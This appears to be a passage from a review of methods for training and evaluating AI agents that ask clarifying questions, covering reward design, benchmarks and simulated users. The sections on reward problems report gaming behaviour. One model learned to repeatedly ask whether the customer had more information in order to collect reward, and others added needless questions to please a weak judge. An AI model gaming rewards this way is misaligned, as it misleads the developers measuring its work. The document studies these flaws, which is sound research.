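Deng and colleagues let the scoring model change during training, and the reward rose steadily. They didn't test a frozen copy, so it is unclear how generally freezing the model matters.

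### A small model that asks on an agent's behalf

Deng and colleagues left the agent unchanged and trained a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask its questions. They used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to handle requests from simulated shop and airline customers. After each tool call, the small model reads the conversation and writes either one question or nothing.

The reward for a question is the change in the log-probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over the words and word fragments in a written statement of that goal. Asking no question earns zero. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned −0.05, because the reply added nothing new. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the customer gave the gift card number.

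The researchers trained the model only on shop conversations, then paired it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

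The average rose by 3.7 percentage points compared with asking no questions, while the total number of steps rose by only 0.3. This is about two more shop tasks and three more airline tasks per agent. The gain is small, but all five agents improved on both kinds of task.

The weakest agents had little more to gain from better questions. Qwen3-8B solved 15.4% of tasks from vague requests, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and only 18.0% when the customer explained everything in the first message. Most of its failures therefore had some cause other than missing information.

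### Rewards that teach the wrong question

A simulated user who is too helpful can make a useless question look valuable. Deng and colleagues first trained their model with τ-Bench's usual simulated customer, which revealed the next part of its goal in response to almost any question. The model soon learned to keep asking whether the customer had any more information to provide. This earned high rewards but didn't generalize to harder cases. The researchers then switched to a stricter customer that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

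The strict customer has the opposite fault. A model trained with it learns never to ask general questions, even though real people may give useful answers to them. CIGAsk's simulated user also objects to vague questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues checked whether their assistant had exploited its simulated user. In 31% of 667 answers, the user gave two or more hidden details, though it was instructed to give one at a time. The assistant hadn't asked at all about only 1% of the details given, which suggests that it mostly earned its reward. But in 81% of cases the assistant had named only the topic, not the particular property. Since the reward didn't depend on the length of questions and answers, it favoured fitting as much as possible into each one.

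Training also suffers when simulated users are inaccurate, because a good question can easily go unrewarded. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous queries, the smaller model's reply matched the user's intent only once. A 7-billion-parameter model replied correctly all eight times, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

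Some developers have a judge model rate the question itself, so that the reward doesn't depend on the reply. *SpeakRL* (2025) includes such a judge in its reward and reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's. But a judge can reward questions that merely sound attentive. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to add unnecessary clarifying questions, which worked less well on a stronger judge. When Deng and colleagues replaced their reward with a judge's ratings, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell to 13.2%, below the 15.4% it achieved with no questions.

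Even with a perfect simulated user, a reward for information can favour questions whose answers don't affect what the agent does. Suppose developers trained a model on many requests like the Berlin one and rewarded it for increasing the log-probability of the user's full intent. Learning which seat the user wants always doubles that probability, so the reward is 1 bit. Learning the day gives 0.15 bits when the user wants the evening before and 3.32 bits when they want the same morning, for an average of 0.47 bits. Each question's average reward is its expected information gain, so the model would learn to ask about the seat, which has the higher average.

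CIGAsk reduces this problem by measuring the probability of the final answer, so a reply that is irrelevant to the answer earns no reward. The reward in the image study counts every hidden detail equally, whether it is the horse and buggy or a tree in the background. The researchers also calculated the results using importance weights assigned by a language model, and the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. The weights would matter more in a task where one mistake is twenty times as bad as another.

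Information can also arrive too late to change anything. One of the airline customers asked for a cabin upgrade costing "up to $600", without making clear whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The small model can ask a question only after a tool call, and in this case the tool call was the purchase. It asked what the customer had meant and got a clear answer, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

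A reward based on the result would address both problems. For each training task, developers could set a penalty for every kind of mistake and for every question, then reward the model for keeping the total low. On requests like the Berlin one, the model would get the highest reward by asking about the day and guessing the seat. None of the three recent studies weighted mistakes by seriousness during training. Doing so would require estimating the penalties for mistakes in thousands of tasks, and any errors in those estimates would affect the trained model's behavior in every later conversation.

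## Checking whether the agent asked the right question

Developers who train a model to ask questions, or add a scoring method to an existing model, need to know whether its questions have improved. The task completion rate doesn't measure this directly, because it depends on much besides the questions. For example, an agent can fail after an excellent question because it misuses the reply, or succeed without asking anything because it guesses correctly.

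### What each measure misses

The common measures can give conflicting results even for the Berlin flight. Suppose a test counts a booking as a success only if both the day and the seat are right. *Regret* here is how much worse off the user is, on average, than under the best plan in the table.

| Plan | Right ticket | Missing details recovered | Questions | Expected total loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
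| Ask nothing | 45% | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ask only about the seat | 90% | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Ask only about the day | 50% | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Ask both | 100% | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Like SAGE-Agent's score, task success counts every mistake equally, so it makes the seat question look far better than the day question. The share of missing details recovered doesn't distinguish the two questions. OR-Clarify partly avoids this problem because its main score requires only the core details. The number of questions the agent asks means little on its own.

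Comparing success at an equal number of questions is fairer, but the result can depend on the number the developer picks. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions in their shop and airline tasks. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. A limit of two brought no improvement, so a developer who tested only that limit would have concluded that the questions didn't help.

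Regret can account for both the stakes and the burden of asking, if the test includes them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* awards 1 point for identifying the right intent and 0 otherwise, then subtracts points for the assistant's words and for faults such as redundant questions. An agent's regret is the difference between its average score and that of a planning program that chooses from a list of useful questions. This can reveal when an agent succeeds only after a needlessly long conversation. But the test treats every intent as equally likely and every mistake as equally bad, so the day and seat questions would earn nearly the same score. It also doesn't subtract points for the words the user has to type.

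User effort therefore needs its own measurements, such as the time spent answering, the length of the questions and replies, and the user's rating. None of these is enough alone. For example, a slow reply may mean that the question was hard or that the user was doing something else.

### Successes with the ambiguity unresolved

An agent that guesses can score well even on tasks designed to require a question. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that see what a person wearing smart glasses sees and carry out requests on copies of sites such as Amazon and YouTube. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. For example, a user asks for the candy right next to a blue bag of Airheads, which has Trolli on its left and Russell Stover on its right. The agent can ask which one the user means, but asking uses one of its 20 steps. The score depends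 only on the final state of the website, so an agent that guesses correctly can score as well as one that asks.

Four models succeeded in 78 of their 112 runs on these tasks, and Chen and colleagues reviewed every success. For each one, they read the request and everything the agent had seen or been told before it selected the item it kept. They recorded whether a reply had settled which item the user meant, whether other evidence had, or whether at least two interpretations still called for different items.

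| Model | Successes reviewed | Settled by a reply | Settled by other evidence | Unresolved | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 23 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 20 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 3 | 3 | 69 | 3 |

In 69 of the 78 successes (88%), the agent chose without knowing which item the user meant. In the candy task, Terra asked, learned that the user meant the one on the left, and added Trolli to the cart. The other three models added Trolli without asking and received the same score.

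The agents asked a question in only three of the 112 runs, and succeeded each time. They also succeeded in 75 of the other 109 runs, or 69%. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing between two items, so the models may often have inferred which meaning was more likely. But when the researchers put the resolved request into words, the same models completed between 96% and 100% of these tasks, although part of that difference arose because the models no longer had to interpret the video.

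The review covers only 28 tasks, many of which appear several times among the successes, and it leaves out the failures. Chen and colleagues report no measure of agreement between reviewers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a video settles what a user means. But even if a third of the "unresolved" labels were wrong, most of the successes would still be guesses.

The benchmark also can't show whether an agent asks *well*, because the agent gets the same prepared reply whatever its first question is.

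### DiscoBench grades the question and the progress separately

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, that an agent answers by searching the web in several steps. The researchers made one to three steps of each question ambiguous. In one question, the agent has to identify a game by the company Pathea that "won an award", which fits two games. If the agent asks about this, a simulated user specifies which award it was. An agent that picks the wrong game gets no warning, because the next step is to look up the game's publisher and both games have one.

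The benchmark scores the agent's questions in three ways. Detection F1 is high only if the agent asks about most of the ambiguities and rarely asks when there is none. The other two scores cover only the steps at which the agent asked something. One is the share of these steps where the question addressed the ambiguity, and the other is the share where the agent asked the right question and then completed the step. These are the results when the prompt did not mention that a question might be ambiguous.

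| Model | Right final answer | Detection F1 | Right question | Right question and step completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 40.8% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 0.81 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 48.6% | 87.9% | 82.3% | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.4% | 42.4% | 90.1% | 83.8% | 0.54 |
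| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% | 44.2% | 91.7% | 86.2% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 (a usage filter blocked 37 tasks) | 27.5% | 45.1% | 87.5% | 76.0% | 0.51 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 24.2% | 47.2% | 91.1% | 75.0% | 0.60 |
| Hunyuan-3.0-Preview | 16.1% | 40.0% | 90.2% | 78.3% | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 78.6% | 60.7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 0.07 |

When the models asked a question, most of them chose the right one about 90% of the time. They differed more in what they did with the reply. Claude and MiMo chose the right question almost equally often, but Claude completed the step after 96% of its right questions and MiMo after 82%. Someone who checked only the final answers might have wrongly concluded that MiMo asked worse questions.

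Qwen has the best score for choosing the right question and the worst score for final answers. It asked fewer than 20 questions in the whole test, so it may have asked only when the ambiguity was obvious. A score that covers only the questions an agent asked can make the agent look much better than it is unless the number of questions appears next to it.

But that doesn't explain the other models' high scores. Tao and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to watch for ambiguity. Across the ten models with results for both prompts, the average number of questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05, while the share of right questions barely changed, from 89.8% to 89.4%. Apparently, the models could have asked more good questions under the original prompt. The accuracy of their final answers improved less, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

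Agents that searched and then asked completed 93.4% of the same set of ambiguous steps on which agents that guessed completed 56.5% after at most three searches and 51.9% after more. Tao and colleagues present this as evidence that agents search when they should ask. The advantage of asking is probably real, but the difference between the two guessing groups is weaker evidence, since harder steps may lead to more searches.

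Gemini 3 Flash both plays the user and judges each step, so if it misunderstands a good question, it may withhold the clue and also mark the question wrong. Because the researchers designed each ambiguity so that a single clue resolves it, the test measures whether an agent can find the one useful question at a step, not whether it can choose the best of several useful questions.

### HotpotQA-FLM holds everything but the question fixed

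In DiscoBench, each model uses the replies to its own questions, so its skill at searching still affects the results. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) removes this influence by having one model ask and another do the task. Its test, HotpotQA-FLM (short for "fact-level masking"), takes trivia questions that require at least two facts and deletes one of those facts.

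The model being tested sees the trivia question and the remaining facts, and asks one question. A small language model replies by picking the most suitable fact from a list of about 40, which includes the deleted one. Another small model then answers the trivia question with the help of that reply. Since this last model is always the same, differences in its answers come from the questions. The researchers score them with

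recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score with the fact missing) ÷ (score with all the facts − score with the fact missing).

On 400 test items, the answering model scored 53.0 when a fact was missing and 71.7 when it had all the facts. GPT-4o's questions raised the score to 61.6, closing about 46% of the gap.

| Who asked | Recovery | Reply was the deleted fact |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 84.4% | 68.5% |
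| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Alexpaca (Llama 3 8B after training) | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| A program that repeats the trivia question | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8% | 23.0% |

The program that repeats the trivia question is a useful baseline, because without it a recovery of 30% would look like skill. Toles and colleagues suspect that the program does well because the model that picks the replies favours facts that share words with the question.

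GPT-4o sometimes asked for information it had already been given. In one item, the task was to find the years when a certain official's president served, and the facts provided included that the official worked in the Nixon administration. GPT-4o asked who the president was, while the person asked when Nixon was president.

Getting the deleted fact is also different from getting a better answer. Alexpaca's questions brought back the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o's, but they improved the final answer on only 72 items, compared with 80 for GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o picked the replies to the person's questions, it chose the deleted fact less than half the time, yet recovery rose to 88.4% because other facts contained the same information. A test that checks only whether a question matches a reference would miss such cases.

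The gap between people and models is less certain than it appears in the table. One of the paper's authors wrote all the human questions and knew how the test worked. Only 114 of the items (28.5%) could improve with any reply. The models also date from 2024, so the method is more useful today than the ranking.

### Simulated users compared with people

No person answers the agent's questions in any of these three tests. Prepared replies and simulated users, which don't get tired, can make a question seem better than it would to someone who found it difficult or annoying.

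*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far between simulated users and people. The study had 451 people play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-Bench, and compared them with 31 simulators using the same agent. The simulators tended to give complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

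If a simulated user volunteers details before the agent asks, the agent has less to find out, so a test may fail to distinguish a good questioner from a poor one. Simulated users also rate agents too highly. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale, so it would be a poor judge of how tiring the questions were.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with simulated and real users had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but differed in content. Simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for real users, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. Matching the length of real conversations therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

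Neither study directly measures how accurately people answer an agent's clarifying questions. The "clarification" score used by Zhou and colleagues covers how users themselves seek information. Their participants also played a customer described in written instructions, so they could read the full intent, much as a simulator can. The image generation study comes closer because real people answered the assistant's questions, but they also had something to consult, in their case a photograph.

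Some developers try to make simulated users less idealized. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, a simulated user may give uncertain, contradictory or off-topic replies. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) adds personas based on records of real conversations, and two people confirmed, without knowing which persona was which, that the personas behaved differently. This shows that the personas vary, but not that they behave like real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that models trained to follow instructions are too predictable and cooperative to stand in for people. Difficult personas are useful for testing whether a questioning method breaks down, but they can't establish how much effort it saves a real user.

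### A test procedure for developers

A developer can combine the strengths of these tests in a procedure that starts with simulated users.

1. Collect complete requests with known right results, and hide at least two details from each. Choose details of unequal importance, and set the loss for each mistake before running the test. If only one detail is missing, the agent has little to choose between.
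2. Run each task once with the full request and once with the details hidden and no questions allowed. These runs give the top and bottom of the recovery scale. Use the same model to carry out the task every time, so that only the questions vary.
3. Mix in requests that need no question, either because they are complete or because the missing detail makes no difference. Report how often the agent asks about them. Otherwise, an agent that always asks will look better than it is.
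4. Give every method the same number of questions, and repeat the test with limits of, for example, one, two and five. Then let the agent decide when to stop, and report that result separately.
5. Have one model draft several questions for each request, and let every method choose from the same drafts. Include a method that picks at random and one that picks the question with the most even split. If the agent can't beat the random choice, any improvement over asking nothing comes from the drafts. If it can't beat the even split, a more complicated score isn't worth the computation.
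6. Try every draft in turn and calculate the regret of the agent's choice. Average the results over several things the user could have meant, weighted by how common they are, because a poor question can turn out well for one particular user.
7. Have two people independently read a sample of the successes and record whether the agent knew enough before it acted.

A developer needs about 390 requests per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, if the methods get different requests. Giving every method the same requests usually reduces this number.

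The developer should then repeat the comparison with people who bring their own requests and can skip a question or stop. Assigning them to methods at random prevents the more patient users from all getting the same one. The developer can record the time they spend, the words they read and write, the questions they skip, and how much effort they say it took. Someone else should check the results against what each person wanted, since users may check less carefully after answering questions. If a method wins with simulated users but loses with a reasonably large group of people, the developer should rely on the results from people.
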